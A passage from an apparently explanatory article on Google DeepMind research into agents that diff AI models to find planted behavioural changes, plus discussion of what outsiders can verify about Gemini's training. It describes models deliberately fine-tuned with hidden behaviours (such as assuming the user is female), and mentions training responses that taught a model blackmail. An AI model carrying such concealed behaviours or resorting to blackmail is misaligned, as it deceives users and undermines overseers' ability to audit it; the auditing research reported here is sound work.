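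The researchers planted subtler changes, such as making a model about 10% wordier or reversing its usual indentation in Python code. They gave the same task to an agent that could question the altered model and a second model for comparison, and to an agent that could question only the altered model. The agent with two models nearly always did better. Two-space indentation is normal, so it stands out as a change only in comparison with a model that uses four spaces. In one example, the single-model agent missed the indentation and reported that the model named all its fictional dogs and cats Barnaby.

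### The test model that was too different

The agents failed on a more realistic planted change. Other researchers had fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to assume that its user was female. This assumption would show up if, for example, someone asked what to wear to a wedding. The diffing agent compared this model with ordinary Gemma and found several differences, but never the intended one.

The differences it did report seemed to be real. The fine-tuned model gave shorter answers with little formatting, and sometimes ignored requests to use Markdown, a simple formatting code. It was also less likely to point out that it was an AI when someone asked for help in a safety-critical situation. The researchers blame the test model. They suspect that fine-tuning had slightly damaged it, and may have damaged many others like it. They tried only this one model before moving on.

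Their explanation is plausible, but it only partly excuses the agent. Real training changes also have conspicuous side effects, and an agent that reports the first difference it can confirm may never find a rare but more important one. A developer checking a new version of Gemini would have the same problem.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found another way such test models can be unrealistic. They compared models' activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, and found strong traces of the training topic even in the first few words of random text. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it generated text also helped reveal the topic. The planted behaviour in models like these may therefore be too easy to find by examining their internals, while the models' side effects make it harder to find from responses alone. Success or failure on these models is weak evidence about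 what would happen with Gemini.

The group calls its diffing agents a proof of concept. It thinks using separate agents to propose and check differences would reduce false alarms, and recommends trying the method on real problems. According to Shah and Farquhar, the agents have already helped several Deep Alignment projects.

### What outsiders can't check

Outsiders could repeat the Gemini comparisons fairly easily, because the group published its prompts and the agents need only the models' responses. The studies of Gemini's training are much harder to check, since nobody outside Google has the pretrained checkpoints or the SFT mixture.

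Google DeepMind also has not disclosed some details of the training. One reader asked whether its SFT-only models used exactly the same data and settings as the start of Gemini's production post-training. The group wrote in its post that it used the Gemini SFT mixture, but gave no settings. If the production models went through a different version of SFT, their similar scores to the SFT-only models would be less direct evidence that the later stages change little.

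Google's official documents don't supply the missing details. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists only broad categories of post-training data, such as instructions paired with responses, human preferences and examples of tool use. That isn't enough to rebuild the SFT mixture or find out how much role-play it contains.

Shah defends a similar lack of detail in Google's frontier safety reports, which cover severe risks from its most advanced models. He told 80,000 Hours that the reports mainly serve to record that the company has formally judged a model to be safe, and that research papers are a better place for the details others need to build on the work. To hold companies to account, he would prefer outside auditors who can see individual test examples and how the company graded them, though he isn't sure this is achievable in the current political climate. An auditor with access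 to the checkpoints and SFT data could also check the Gemini studies without Google publishing the checkpoints or the data.

For now, the best check is to repeat parts of the work with open models. Google DeepMind made this easier by taking its prompts for the response-swapping experiments from Olmo's public data. In later experiments with Gemma and Nemotron, Conmy also found that replacing the responses that taught blackmail worked better than deleting them, so that result doesn't depend on Google's data alone. The claim that SFT drives Gemini's safety properties still depends on Google's data alone, because it is about Gemini.

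Open experiments have the opposite weakness. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in a model's pretraining data affects how well the model behaves, and that later training weakens the effect without removing it. Its models, data and evaluations are public. But as OpenAI points out, earlier work of this kind didn't test frontier models, their reasoning training or realistic agent tasks. OpenAI's midtraining experiment found a much smaller effect on realistic tasks, but outsiders can't retrain its model to find out whether the difference comes from the model's size, its later training or the documents.
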